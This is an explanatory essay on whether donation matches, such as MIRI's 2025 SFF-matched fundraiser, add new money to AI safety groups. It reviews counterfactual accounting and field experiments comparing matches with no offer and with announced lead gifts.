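# Do donation matching campaigns bring new money to AI safety or relabel money it would have received anyway?

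## What a donation match is and how to count new money

In a donation match, one funder, the matcher, offers to add money to a charity in proportion to what other people give it. On December 1, 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the race toward superintelligent AI, announced a match in its first fundraiser in six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grants for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, would add $1 for each $1 that supporters gave by December 31, up to $1.6 million. MIRI (2025) told readers that it would get SFF's money only if donations matched it.

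Supporters gave about $1.8 million and the fund added $1.6 million, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) put the total at $3.4 million. That is how much MIRI received, but it is harder to tell how much more money went to reducing risks from AI than would have without the match. Some of MIRI's supporters would have given anyway. Others may have given to MIRI instead of a similar group, and Tallinn funds dozens of other groups that could have used the $1.6 million. Money is new only in comparison with what would have happened without the match, which grantmakers call the counterfactual.

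### The price of giving

The matching rate, written m, is the number of dollars the matcher adds for each dollar given. A donor who gives d dollars therefore sends the charity d × (1 + m) dollars. Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, a review of the experiments on matching, define the price of giving as what a donor must pay for the charity to receive one dollar:

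p = 1 / (1 + m)

With no match, m is 0 and the price is $1. A match of $1 for each $1 lowers the price to 1 / (1 + 1) = $0.50, and a match of $3 for each $1 lowers it to 1 / (1 + 3) = $0.25. Match rates can also be below one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide for applicants, *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, lets each charity propose its own rate. The lowest sample rate in the guide is $0.25 for each $1, which gives a price of $0.80.

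Ratios such as "3:1" are ambiguous because the notation doesn't show whose dollars come first. The economists Karlan and List, in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, put the matcher's first, so their "$3:$1" means $3 from the matcher for each $1 from the donor. Tallinn has offered an unconditional $5 million toward a prize for safety inspections at AI companies, plus another $5 million in matching funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charity funding platform, gives the match as a "1:2 matching rate". Readers have to work out from the prize's $20 million ceiling that he would add $0.50 for each $1 donated, not $2.

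The quoted price of giving holds only until donations reach the match's cap. MIRI's supporters exceeded the cap by about $0.2 million, so in hindsight no single supporter who gave less than that changed how much MIRI got from the fund, although together they did. They could hardly have known this when they gave, because more than two thirds of the money came in on or after December 25, and MIRI's first count in January was only a little over $1.6 million.

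A match affects two totals that are easy to confuse. Charity receipts are everything the charity gets, including the matcher's money, and checkbook giving is what donors pay. Suppose a match adds $1 for each $1 donated. If a donor gives $100 with or without the match, charity receipts double to $200 and checkbook giving doesn't change. If a donor would have given $100 without the match but gives $60 with it, receipts still rise from $100 to $120, but checkbook giving falls by $40.

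Epperson and Reif relate the two totals using the price elasticity of charity receipts, which is the percentage change in receipts for each 1 percent change in the price. At an elasticity of −1, receipts grow by the matching rate (a match of $0.50 for each $1 raises them by 50 percent) and checkbook giving does not change. Between −1 and 0, the match crowds out some of the donors' own giving, and below −1 it draws extra money from them.

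Theory alone doesn't settle how a match changes what donors give. A donor who cares about what the charity can do may give more because each dollar now goes further, or less because the matcher is already paying for part of the work. A donor who gives purely for the satisfaction of giving, which economists call warm glow, has no reason to change the gift. In most field experiments, donors gave more of their own money under a match. But Karlan and List, who wrote to more than 50,000 past donors of one nonprofit, found that match rates above $1 for each $1 had no additional effect.

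A funder can also give a large sum without the matching condition. This is called a lead gift, and the charity announces it to other donors as already made. A lead gift leaves the price of giving at $1, because the lead donor gives the same amount whatever later donors do. Tallinn could have given MIRI the $1.6 million outright and let it announce the gift, so a match has to do better than a lead gift as well as no large gift.

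### Who pays for AI safety groups

AI safety groups are nonprofits that work on technical research, policy, training or public advocacy to reduce risks from advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists several of the better known ones in the results of its 2025 grant round, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025): METR, which tests what new models can do; the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies policy; MATS, which trains researchers; and MIRI. A few large funders supply most of the money. Manifund's rough figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million across the funders in its table, with some overlap between rows. Of that, $409 million, or 72 percent, came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Individual groups also get most of their money from a few funders.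 The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and SFF.

Matches are small compared with these sums. Of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, about $9.7 million was conditional on outside donations. One percent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety was $4.1 million, more than MIRI's entire December fundraiser. A count of new money has to include what large funders do, because a small change in one large funder's giving could outweigh a successful campaign.

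### Adding up the changes

Net new money is the rise in total funding for AI safety groups, from all sources, compared with the counterfactual. It splits by who is paying:

Net new money = change in matched donors' gifts to all AI safety groups + change in the matcher's gifts to all AI safety groups + change in every other funder's gifts to all AI safety groups

The donors' term includes only what donors give out of their own pockets, so the sum counts the matcher's dollars only once. Each change is the difference between what a party gave and what it would have given if nobody had offered the match.

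The charity evaluator GiveWell has used the same kind of subtraction for years in a different field. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) imagines a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, causing a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. GiveWell's old method divided the combined $10,000 by 1,000 lives, giving $10 per life saved. Its newer method counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives the government's money would have saved elsewhere, giving about $6.67 for each of the remaining 750 lives. The subtraction makes the charity look more cost-effective in this example, but it can make other programs look less so, because a charity's spending can also displace money that another funder would have supplied, which GiveWell calls "funging".

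In an invented example, a matcher offers one AI safety group $1 for every $1 donated, up to $1.0 million. Donors claim the full match, so the group announces $2.0 million. Without the match, the same donors would have given that group $0.75 million and other AI safety groups $0.10 million, so they have added $0.15 million to the field. The matcher would have given $0.90 million of its $1.0 million to AI safety groups anyway, so it has added $0.10 million. A third funder, which had planned to give $2.00 million to various AI safety groups, sees that this group is doing well and cuts its grant to the group by $0.05 million.

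| Invented example: gifts to all AI safety groups, $ million | Without the match | With the match | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched donors | 0.85 | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| Matcher | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Other funder | 2.00 | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| Total | 3.75 | 3.95 | +0.20 |

Of the $2.0 million that the group announced, $0.20 million is new to the field.

Now suppose the matcher would have spent all $1.0 million on something other than AI safety if nobody had claimed it. The matcher's term rises from $0.10 million to $1.00 million, and net new money rises from $0.20 million to $1.10 million. The donors behave the same way in both cases, and a fundraiser could not tell from the group's accounts which one had occurred.

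The matcher's term matters this much because the matcher supplies so much of the headline total. The matcher's share of charity receipts is m / (1 + m), or 1 − p, which is half for a match of $1 for each $1 and three quarters for a match of $3 for each $1. The more generous the match, the more the result depends on what the matcher would otherwise have done. This also affects the price of giving for a donor who cares about the field rather than one group. Under a $1-for-$1 match, if $0.90 of every matching dollar would have reached AI safety groups anyway, a donor's $1 draws in only $0.10 of additional money. The donor then pays 1 / 1.10, or about $0.91, for each additional dollar the field receives, rather than the $0.50 the advertised match implies.

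A fully claimed match is weak evidence about any of these terms. Under SFF's rules, a gift that a donor promised before the fund announced the match still counts toward it, provided the money arrives afterward. A gift from someone who never heard of the match also counts. The rules require an outside donor to give real money within the window, which a fund can verify from receipts, but they don't require the fund to establish why the donor gave.

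Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every term is an estimate. GiveWell estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that a further round of malaria-prevention drugs would go unfunded without its recommended charity. For a further distribution of bednets, it put the chance at only about 40 percent, because more funders are ready to pay for nets. It also warned that these estimates involve more guesswork than most of its cost-effectiveness work. AI safety has fewer funders to track, which makes estimating easier, but their plans are often private.

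The third term is hard to estimate even after a campaign ends, as MIRI's fundraiser shows. In January 2026, with the campaign still short of its $6 million goal, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it. Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterward. If the anonymous donor was filling a gap, another $1 million from December's supporters might have reduced that gift by a similar amount and added little overall. If the donor was responding to the campaign's success, part of the $2.9 million should be credited to the match. MIRI's account is consistent with both explanations.

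### Where to draw the boundary

The sum above takes in all AI safety groups and stops there. A wider or narrower boundary gives a different answer from the same events, and both kinds are in common use. Sticking with the invented example, suppose in addition that:

- the matcher's $0.90 million would have gone to AI safety groups other than this one, and its remaining $0.10 million to charities outside the field;
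- $0.10 million of the donors' extra $0.15 million would have gone to charities outside the field, and the rest to their own spending;
- the third funder moves the $0.05 million it saved to global health;
- the donors, having given more this year, give AI safety groups $0.10 million less next year.

| Boundary (same invented example) | Net new money, $ million |
|---|---|
| The one group, this year | 1.20 |
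| All AI safety groups, this year | 0.20 |
| All AI safety groups, two years | 0.10 |
| All charity, this year | 0.05 |

A group's director can truthfully report the top row to a board, and an economist who studies generosity will care most about the bottom row. To judge whether matching brings new money to AI safety, we need to count donations to the whole field, over as many years as the evidence allows.

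Real offers raise the same problem. AI Safety Camp, a training program for newcomers to the field, advertised a match from SFF of $1 for each $1 up to $110,000. The camp was unusually frank about what would happen to any unmatched money, saying the fund "would not spend the money for a while, and then spend it elsewhere". For the camp, all $110,000 depends on its donors. All of it is also new money for the field in the current year, because the fund would otherwise have held on to it. Over several years, most of that gain probably disappears. Manifund's digest describes most of SFF's grants as going to reduce extinction-level risks from AI, so "elsewhere" likely means another AI safety group.

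Opinions differ about how strict the boundary should be. A blog post, *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), starts from an offer to give $50 to the Against Malaria Foundation if someone else does a certain thing. It lists ten things the person making the offer might do with the $50 if the other declines. These include giving it to the same charity anyway, giving it to a similar one and waiting until next year, and the list ends with spending it on a restaurant meal and setting fire to it. The author thinks only the last two should be called "counterfactual", but concedes that so high a standard might leave nobody able to use the term. In July 2026 the author relaxed the standard slightly to include money that would otherwise have gone to a charity the person making the offer thinks is far less effective.

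That amendment requires a value judgment, as does GiveWell's count of lives. Net new money is a cruder measure because it counts a dollar the same wherever in the field it goes. A match that moves $1 million from one AI safety group to a much better one scores zero, though a donor might consider the shift valuable. The advantage of net new money is that dollars can be traced, while funders disagree about the quality of AI safety groups.

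Of the boundaries on a count of new money, campaign reports most often leave out the time period, and a short period can mislead even about charities that took no part. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) tracked donations to many charities before and after major fundraising appeals. Gifts to the charity making the appeal rose, and donors did not offset the rise by giving less later. Gifts to other charities also rose, but only because donors gave earlier than they otherwise would have, and those gifts fell afterward. A count that ended soon after an appeal would have included this second rise as new money.

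## Do donors give more when their gifts are matched?

Researchers can estimate what a campaign's donors would have given without the match by sending the matching offer to a randomly chosen group and an ordinary appeal to the rest. If the first group gives more of its own money, the match has produced new giving for that charity.

### A mailing to 50,083 past donors

Karlan and List ran the best known of these experiments in August 2005 with a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit. They wrote to everyone who had given to it since 1991, except people who had asked to leave the mailing list or had given more than $1,000. All 50,083 got the same four-page letter about Supreme Court nominations. For 33,396 of them, an extra paragraph announced that a "concerned fellow member" would match their gifts, and the reply card repeated the terms in bold type. The other 16,687 got no match offer,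 and their reply card had a large logo in place of the terms.

The terms also varied at random. The member offered $1, $2 or $3 for each $1 given. The limit on the matching money was $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or unstated. A worked example showed what the charity would receive if the reader gave 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times their largest past gift. The offer was genuine because anonymous supporters had agreed to pay only as others gave.

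| Karlan and List's results | No offer | $1 for each $1 | $2 for each $1 | $3 for each $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 16,687 | 11,133 | 11,134 | 11,129 |
| Share of people who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average gift of those who gave | $45.54 | $45.14 | $45.34 | $41.25 |
| Checkbook giving per letter | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Charity receipts per letter | $0.81 | $1.87 | $3.08 | $3.75 |

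Across the three match rates, letters offering a match raised an average of $0.97 each, compared with $0.81 for letters without one, a rise of 19 percent. The share of people who gave rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. The average gift did not rise, so the gain came from people who would otherwise have given nothing. Neither the limit on the matching money nor the size of the worked example made a meaningful difference.

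The rise in the number of givers is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in dollars is less certain. The gain was $0.154 per letter with a standard error of $0.083, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1 percent to +39 percent. Epperson and Reif note that the gain is statistically significant only when the three match rates are pooled.

Nearly all of the 19 percent increase came from states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004. There the match raised what donors themselves gave from $0.69 to $1.06 per letter, or 55 percent. In states that voted for John Kerry, donors gave $0.90 per letter with or without the match. Most of the group's members were Democrats, so the people who responded were mostly in a political minority in their state. The county's politics made no difference, since donors in Democratic counties of Bush states responded to the match and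 donors in Republican counties of Kerry states did not. Karlan and List suggest that an offer from a fellow member may have triggered a sense of shared identity in a political minority, but they could not test this. The 19 percent figure averages a large effect in Bush states and no effect in Kerry states, and another charity's list could have a very different mix of donors who respond and donors who don't.

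### Other field experiments

Some later experiments found bigger gains. According to Epperson and Reif's tables, checkbook giving rose 38 to 52 percent in experiments by Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014), Eckel and Grossman (2017), and Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), who wrote to opera-goers.

Other studies found no gain. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) tested matches of $1 and $0.33 for each $1 in two mailings to nearly 20,000 past donors of a charity. Across the whole sample, giving rose only after the match deadline passed. When the letter described the smaller match as $25 for each $75 instead of $1 for each $3, people gave less, perhaps because some thought they had to give $75 to qualify. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Helms McCarty, Diette and Holloway (2018) tried matches of $0.10 and $1 for each $1 and concluded that their charity's donors did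 not generally respond to matching offers.

A few studies found that donors gave less when offered a match. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) reports an experiment with letters to Sierra Club supporters about a project that would go ahead only if gifts reached a target. Supporters offered a match gave about 10 percent less than those who were not. The target may explain this, because a match reduces what donors must give to reach it. Gee and Schreck (2018) found a similar fall among fewer than 600 former participants in an education program. Eckel and Grossman (2008) found the largest fall when they offered current members of a nonprofit a match of $0.25 or $0.33 for each $1. About 19 percent of those members gave, compared with nearly 29 percent of members who got no offer.

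| Field experiment | Match for each $1 | People offered it | Checkbook giving, compared with no offer | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and colleagues (2014) | $1 | 10,000 | +52% | significant at 1% |
| Huck and colleagues (2015) | $0.50 | 3,745 | +50% | significant at 5% |
| Huck and colleagues (2015) | $1 | 3,718 | +38% | significant at 10% |
| Eckel and Grossman (2017) | $0.33 | 4,834 | +47% | significant, level not given |
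| Eckel and Grossman (2017) | $0.25 | 4,462 | +39% | significant, level not given |
| Karlan and List | $1 to $3 | 33,396 | +19% | significant at 10% |
| Karlan and colleagues | $0.33 or $1 | 13,152 | no clear change | not significant |
| Helms McCarty and colleagues | $0.10 or $1 | 4,241 | no clear change | not significant |
| Gee and Schreck (2018) | $1 | 599 | −9% | not tested |
| Rondeau and List | $1 | 750 | −10% | not tested |
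| Eckel and Grossman (2008), current members | $0.25 or $0.33 | 2,400 | −46% to −47% | not tested |

The loss of nearly half in the last row overstates the damage because the comparison group happened to include 55 gifts averaging about $1,871, while the other members who gave averaged $85. But fewer members also gave, and Epperson and Reif calculated that this drop was very unlikely to be due to chance.

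Many of these experiments were too small to detect an effect of the size Karlan and List found. Kuhn, who reviewed the literature on a personal blog, notes that only about 1 percent of people typically give when there is no match, so an experiment needs tens of thousands of subjects. By the standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1.8 to 2.2 percent requires about 19,000 people in each group. Helms McCarty and colleagues' $1 match raised the share of people who gave from 3.0 to 3.6 percent, a bigger gain than Karlan and List's, but only about 2,100 people were offered the match and the result was not statistically significant. Small samples also cast doubt on the large gains at the top of the table, because a small experiment tends to reach significance only when chance has inflated its result. The 2011 mailing by Karlan, List and Shafir is harder to dismiss because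 it was one of the larger experiments.

The experiments also differ on which donors respond to a match. Karlan and List found that a match worked better on people whose past gifts were small, and slightly better on people who had not yet given that year. By contrast, Karlan, List and Shafir found that active donors responded well, while the match reduced the number of lapsed donors who gave. In Eckel and Grossman's 2008 experiment, current members, the most active group, responded worst.

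### Why theory allows any answer

Suppose three people would each give a charity $100 without a match, and someone then offers to match their gifts dollar for dollar. Ann wants the charity to be $100 better off because of her, so she gives $50. Ben gives $100, as he does every year. Carla gives $120 because she sees that each dollar she gives now brings the charity two. Including the match, the charity receives $100 from Ann's gift, $200 from Ben's and $240 from Carla's.

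Ann and Carla can have the same motive, altruism, which to economists means caring about how much the charity receives. Whether altruistic donors give more or less under a match depends on how much they value further results against other uses of the money. Adena, Hakimov and Huck (2022), in *Charitable Giving by the Poor*, argue that income affects this balance. In their model, when a match lowers the price of giving, poor people who had given nothing make small gifts, while comfortable people are more likely to cut large ones. Their experiment, with more than 180,000 clients of a lender in Kyrgyzstan, found the extra small gifts and no cuts to large ones, but it compared a match with an announced gift rather than with no offer.

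Ben's behavior fits warm glow, the satisfaction a donor gets from giving, which depends on the size of his own gift. Karlan and List note that warm glow should matter more as the number of donors grows, because each gift then makes less difference to the total. Most models assume people care about both warm glow and the total raised, a mixture called impure altruism.

A match could also put people off. Someone who gives out of a sense of duty may feel that an incentive turns the gift into a transaction. In other settings, psychologists and economists have found that payment weakened people's existing reasons for doing something. If enough donors reacted this way, even charity receipts could fall. Epperson and Reif think this is not a major factor, because checkbook giving seldom falls in the experiments. They also think checkbook giving rises too often for pure warm glow to fully explain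 the results.

Karlan and List's results are also hard to explain by altruism. Raising the match from $1 to $3 for each $1 donated halved the price of getting a dollar to the charity, from 50 cents to 25 cents, but did not lead donors to give more. Perhaps the news that somebody was willing to match gifts mattered more than the price. At any matching rate, the offer may have suggested to readers that the charity was worth supporting or that the moment was urgent.

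Some donors never face the lower price, because they don't believe the offer or don't notice it. Karlan and List mention that people may see a match as a marketing trick and assume that the matcher will pay regardless. For a donor who believes that, getting another dollar to the charity still costs $1. In Eckel and Grossman's 2017 experiment, donors had to tick a box to have their gift matched, and more than a quarter of those who gave left it blank.

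### Does a more generous match do more?

Epperson and Reif found no field experiment in which raising a match rate that already worked led to a further significant rise in what donors gave, not counting the match, though fundraisers often assume that a $3 match for each $1 is more persuasive than a $1 match. On a German long-distance bus line, passengers could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their trip. When the company matched each offset one for one, 31 percent of passengers bought one, about five percentage points more than with no match. When it matched them three for one, 29 percent did.

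Some evidence does suggest that larger matches attract more donors. In an experiment where shoppers returning bottles and cans could donate their deposits, 14 percent donated with a one-for-one match, 17 percent with three for one and 19 percent with five for one. The effect came mainly from women. Matches can also be too small to notice. In Eckel and Grossman's 2017 experiment, a match of $0.33 for each $1 increased the number of donors, but a match of $0.25 had no clear effect on it.

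In Karlan and List's experiment, higher match rates drew out less of other people's money per matching dollar. A match of $1 for each $1 donated raised donors' own giving by $0.12 per letter and cost the matcher $0.94 per letter, so each matching dollar drew out about $0.13. Each matching dollar drew out $0.10 when the match was $2 for each $1, and $0.04 when it was $3. The charity collected far more per letter at the higher rates, but almost all of the increase was the matcher's money.

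### What the pooled estimates mean

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) combines 137 estimates from 26 papers. The pooled price elasticity of charity receipts was −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates, in which a third party refunds part of the gift to the donor. On Epperson and Reif's scale, where −1 means unchanged checkbook giving, −2.44 would mean that a $1-for-$1 match leads donors to write checks nearly three times as large. No field experiment in the table found an increase close to that.

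The two papers measure elasticity differently. Epperson and Reif's benchmark corresponds to a logarithmic elasticity, the change in the logarithm of receipts divided by the change in the logarithm of the price. When Clochard and colleagues had to compute an elasticity themselves, they used a simpler formula:

elasticity = (proportional change in giving) ÷ (change in the price of giving)

A $1-for-$1 match cuts the price of getting $1 to a charity from $1 to $0.50. If donors write the same checks as before, the charity's receipts, including the match, double. The elasticity of receipts with respect to price is then 100% ÷ −50% = −2, or −1 if both changes are measured in logarithms.

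| Response to a match of $1 for each $1 | Check | Charity receives | Elasticity of receipts, simple formula | Elasticity of receipts, logarithmic | Elasticity of checkbook giving, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann halves her gift | $50 | $100 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Ben gives the same | $100 | $200 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Carla gives more | $120 | $240 | −2.8 | −1.26 | −0.4 |

With the simple formula, the elasticity of receipts also depends on the matching rate when donors don't change their checks. It is then −(1 + m), or −4 for a match of $3 for each $1. Karlan and List's donors gave about 15 percent more of their own money with both a $1 match and a $3 match, yet the formula gives elasticities of −2.6 at $1 and −4.8 at $3.

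Clochard and colleagues' dataset mixes the two scales. They used the original paper's elasticity unchanged where it reported one, and otherwise applied the formula. The averages barely changed when they repeated the analysis with elasticities they computed themselves wherever they could, so the mixture probably distorts the average little. But because the scales are mixed, −2.44 has no single benchmark for "no new giving".

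The elasticity of checkbook giving avoids the problem because it is zero on either scale when donors don't change what they pay. Clochard and colleagues' regression implies an elasticity of about −0.36 for matches. A $1-for-$1 match would then raise checkbook giving by about 18 percent, close to what Karlan and List found. A simple average of the match estimates, weighting small and large studies equally, is −0.63, which implies an increase of about 31 percent.

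Even 18 percent may be too high. The less precise studies in the dataset tend to report stronger effects, a pattern that appears when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished. The authors corrected for it by estimating what a perfectly precise study would find, which lowered the checkbook elasticity for matches and rebates together from −0.50 to −0.29. For a $1-for-$1 match, that is equivalent to lowering the gain from 25 percent to 14 percent. They warn that the correction goes too far if the pattern comes from real differences between studies. They could not test properly for p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until a result becomes significant.

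An average is also a poor guide to the next campaign. Clochard and colleagues would expect a new study's checkbook elasticity to fall between −1.68 and +0.69. For a match of $1 for each $1, that means anything from an 84 percent rise to a 34 percent fall in checkbook giving.

The results also depend on which studies are included. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Clochard and colleagues used 151 estimates from 33 papers and reported −1.98 for matches. In the revision, this headline figure strengthened to −2.44, but the simple average for checkbook giving under a match shrank by about half, from −1.21 to −0.63. The stronger headline figure therefore did not mean that the evidence for new giving had improved.

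Only 11 of the 28 separate studies in the revised dataset are experiments built into real fundraising. Twelve took place in laboratories and five online, and in 15 the participants donated money the researchers had just given them. Elasticity did not differ significantly overall between laboratory studies and the rest, but the advantage of matches over rebates was smaller outside the laboratory.

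### Matches against rebates

In theory, a 50 percent rebate and a $1-for-$1 match are the same offer. A donor can give $100 and get $50 back, or give $50 and have the matcher add $50. Either way, the donor spends $50 and the charity receives $100. But in the laboratory, Eckel and Grossman (2003) found that charities received 20 to 100 percent more under matches than under equivalent rebates, and Clochard and colleagues find that this advantage persists across the literature.

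Much of the gap between matches and rebates would appear if people chose the size of their check and paid little attention to the terms. A person who writes a $100 check under either offer sends the charity $200 with the match and $100 with the rebate. Clochard and colleagues found no significant difference between the checks people wrote under the two schemes. Their estimates imply that a match of $1 for each $1 raises what donors pay after any refund by about 20 percent, while a 50 percent rebate lowers it by about 21 percent, because donors do not write large enough checks to offset the refund.

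Epperson and Reif describe a model by Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm that explains why donors respond differently to matches and rebates, without assuming that they are inattentive. If warm glow comes from the size of the check, a rebate makes both warm glow and results cheaper, while a match makes only results cheaper, so the two offers give donors different incentives.

Diederich, Eckel and colleagues (2021), in *Subsidizing unit donations*, asked 558 people in an online survey how many $0.50 food packages they would fund for malnourished children in South Sudan. Matches, rebates and plain discounts raised equal amounts overall. Rebates led more people to give, while matches led to larger gifts.

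*Should Charitable and Political Donations Benefit from Similar Tax Treatments* (2026), a survey experiment with 12,600 people, found that when a government matches donations, people are less likely to give, but donors give more. Karlan and List found the opposite pattern, with more people giving but no increase in the average gift. The 2026 experiment is weak evidence about private campaigns because it compares tax schemes, and a government is a different kind of matcher from a fellow supporter.

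### Applying the estimates to AI safety donors

If a match of $1 for each $1 raises what donors themselves give by 15 to 19 percent, then 13 to 16 cents of every dollar they give during the match is new to the charity, and they would have given the rest anyway. MIRI's supporters gave about $1.8 million during its December 2025 match. If they responded as Karlan and List's donors did on average, roughly $0.3 million of that was extra. The confidence interval around Karlan and List's estimate gives a range of zero to about $0.5 million.

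None of these experiments drew its donors from AI safety, and donors there may respond less to a match. Karlan and List left out people who had given more than $1,000, and among the rest the match worked better on those whose past gifts were below the median of $35. A campaign that raises $1.8 million in a month probably depends on much larger gifts. Some AI safety donors also follow the debate over what makes a match counterfactual, and may discount the advertised match. But people who give to a small field may resemble the active supporters in Karlan, List and Shafir's mailing, who did respond to a match.

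## Does a match beat simply announcing the gift?

In an experiment that compares a match with no offer, such as Karlan and List's civil liberties mailing, people offered the match learn both that a wealthy donor backs the charity and that their own gifts will go further. People told only about a lead gift learn just the first, so researchers have to compare a match with a lead gift of the same size to isolate the effect of the matching condition.

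### The Munich opera experiment

In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to 25,000 people who had bought tickets in the previous year, asking for donations to workshops that introduce children from disadvantaged areas to opera. An anonymous donor had put up €60,000. Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, randomly divided the recipients into six groups, whose letters differed in a single paragraph. One group's letter didn't mention the donor. Another group read that he was giving €60,000 and that the project still needed more. The other four read that he would give up to €60,000 by adding to donations that arrived within four weeks, on terms that varied by group.

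| What the letter offered | Share who gave | Average gift of those who gave | Checkbook giving per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a large gift | 3.7% | €74.30 | €2.79 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | 3.5% | €132.00 | €4.62 |
| Match of €0.50 for each €1 | 4.2% | €101.00 | €4.19 |
| Match of €1 for each €1 | 4.2% | €92.30 | €3.84 |
| Match of €1 for each €1, only on gifts above €50 | 4.3% | €97.90 | €4.18 |
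| €20 added to any gift | 4.7% | €69.20 | €3.27 |

Each row covers about 3,750 people. Announcing the gift raised checkbook giving by 66 percent. It did not bring in more donors, but the median gift doubled from €50 to €100. With the €1 match, donors gave 38 percent more than with the letter that had no large gift, but 17 percent less than with the announced gift alone.

The €7.70 per letter that the opera received with the €1 match includes the donor's money, but the €4.62 for the lead gift leaves out his €60,000, so the two can't be compared directly. If the donor had instead given the €14,310 he paid in the €1 match group as a lead gift, and people in that group had given as much per letter as those who read about the lead gift, the opera would have received about €31,500 instead of €28,620.

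The evidence that a match does worse than a lead gift is weaker than these averages suggest. Only about 130 to 155 people gave in each group, and chance could easily produce a gap of €0.78 per letter (p = 0.35). The 95 percent confidence interval for the €1 match runs from roughly 43 percent less than the lead gift to 22 percent more. The average gift fell from €132 to €92.30, a statistically significant drop, partly because a match also draws in small donors. But even if all the extra donors had given nothing, the average would have fallen only to about €111, so some regular donors probably cut their gifts. Steffen Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary for fundraisers, leaves out this uncertainty.

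### Why a match can draw less than a lead gift

Suppose a donor is thinking of giving a charity $60. She learns that a wealthy person has given it a large sum, takes this as a sign that the charity is good, and decides that she wants it to receive $100 because of her. If the large sum is a lead gift, she has to give the full $100. If it is a dollar-for-dollar match, she can give $50 and let the matcher supply the rest. The news would raise her gift by $40, but the match would then lower it by $50, so she would give $10 less than she first had in mind.

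Few donors fix on a target so firmly. Huck and colleagues estimated a model in which the donor weighs each euro the charity receives against what it costs her. The first euro is worth θ to her, and the value of each further euro falls at a rate α. She keeps giving until another euro is worth no more than the price of giving, p:

θ − α × r = p, so the charity receives r = (θ − p) / α and she pays p × r

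A lead gift works by changing θ, and a match works by lowering p as well. Their preferred estimate of α is 0.013. Putting it into the formula, and leaving aside the attraction of round numbers such as €50 and €100, gives these results:

| Her gift if the charity announces a lead gift | Her gift under a match of €1 for each €1 | Charity receives under the match |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | up to €19 | up to €38 |
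| €20 | €29 | €58 |
| €38 | €38 | €77 |
| €100 | €69 | €138 |

In the model, a match raises more than simply announcing the gift from people who would have given less than about €38, but it raises less from everyone above that. The average gift under the lead gift was €132, so a match would lose the opera more from large donors than it gained from small ones. Huck and colleagues also estimated that about a third of people give purely for warm glow, so the terms of the offer make no difference to them.

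A match can do better than an announced gift where donors are poor. Adena and colleagues compared the two in Kyrgyzstan, and Huck reports that matching raised total giving by 37 percent.

### The model's advice to the opera

Huck and colleagues used the model to predict how much donors would give under schemes the opera had not tried. They predicted €4.93 per letter for the lead gift, €3.77 for a 1:1 match, €3.19 for a 2:1 match and €2.84 for a 3:1 match. None of the main alternatives they tried beat the lead gift, although a few very small matches raised slightly more. They advised announcing the gift without using it to match donations.

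The predictions for generous matches deserve caution, because the opera never offered more than €1 for each €1 given. Karlan and List's American donors did not cut their gifts as the match rose from $1 to $3 for each $1 given. For the letter that added €20 to any gift, the model predicted an average gift of €107, but people gave an average of €69.20. Many people who got that letter gave exactly €20, perhaps because it made that amount seem natural. In theory, many should have given only €1, since that was enough to bring the opera the extra €20.

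### A challenge gift at the Sierra Club

Rondeau and List also tested a lead gift, which they call a challenge gift, in letters sent in 2004 by the Sierra Club's British Columbia chapter. The chapter asked 3,000 supporters, in four equal groups, to help expand its environmental lessons in schools. It promised to refund every donation if a group missed its goal.

| What the letter offered | People who gave, of 750 | Average gift | Total given |
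|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of $5,000, no large gift | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 |
| Goal of $5,000, challenge gift of $2,500 | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 |
| Goal of $5,000, first $2,500 matched $1 for each $1 | 36 | $34.31 | $1,235 |
| Goal of $2,500, no large gift | 34 | $27.79 | $945 |

The letter announcing a challenge gift raised $1,620 from supporters, 31 percent more than the $1,235 raised by the letter offering a match, but none of Rondeau and List's tests could rule out chance. The $1,620 excludes a $400 check that a supporter wrote by mistake and withdrew. A single gift of that size is larger than the $385 gap between the two letters.

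Because of the refund promise, this experiment also did not test the price of giving. Under either offer, donors got their money back if their group missed its goal, and the club could spend the full $2,500 if the group reached it. The offers were the same deal described in two ways, so any real difference in results must come from how people read the words "matching" and "start-up money".

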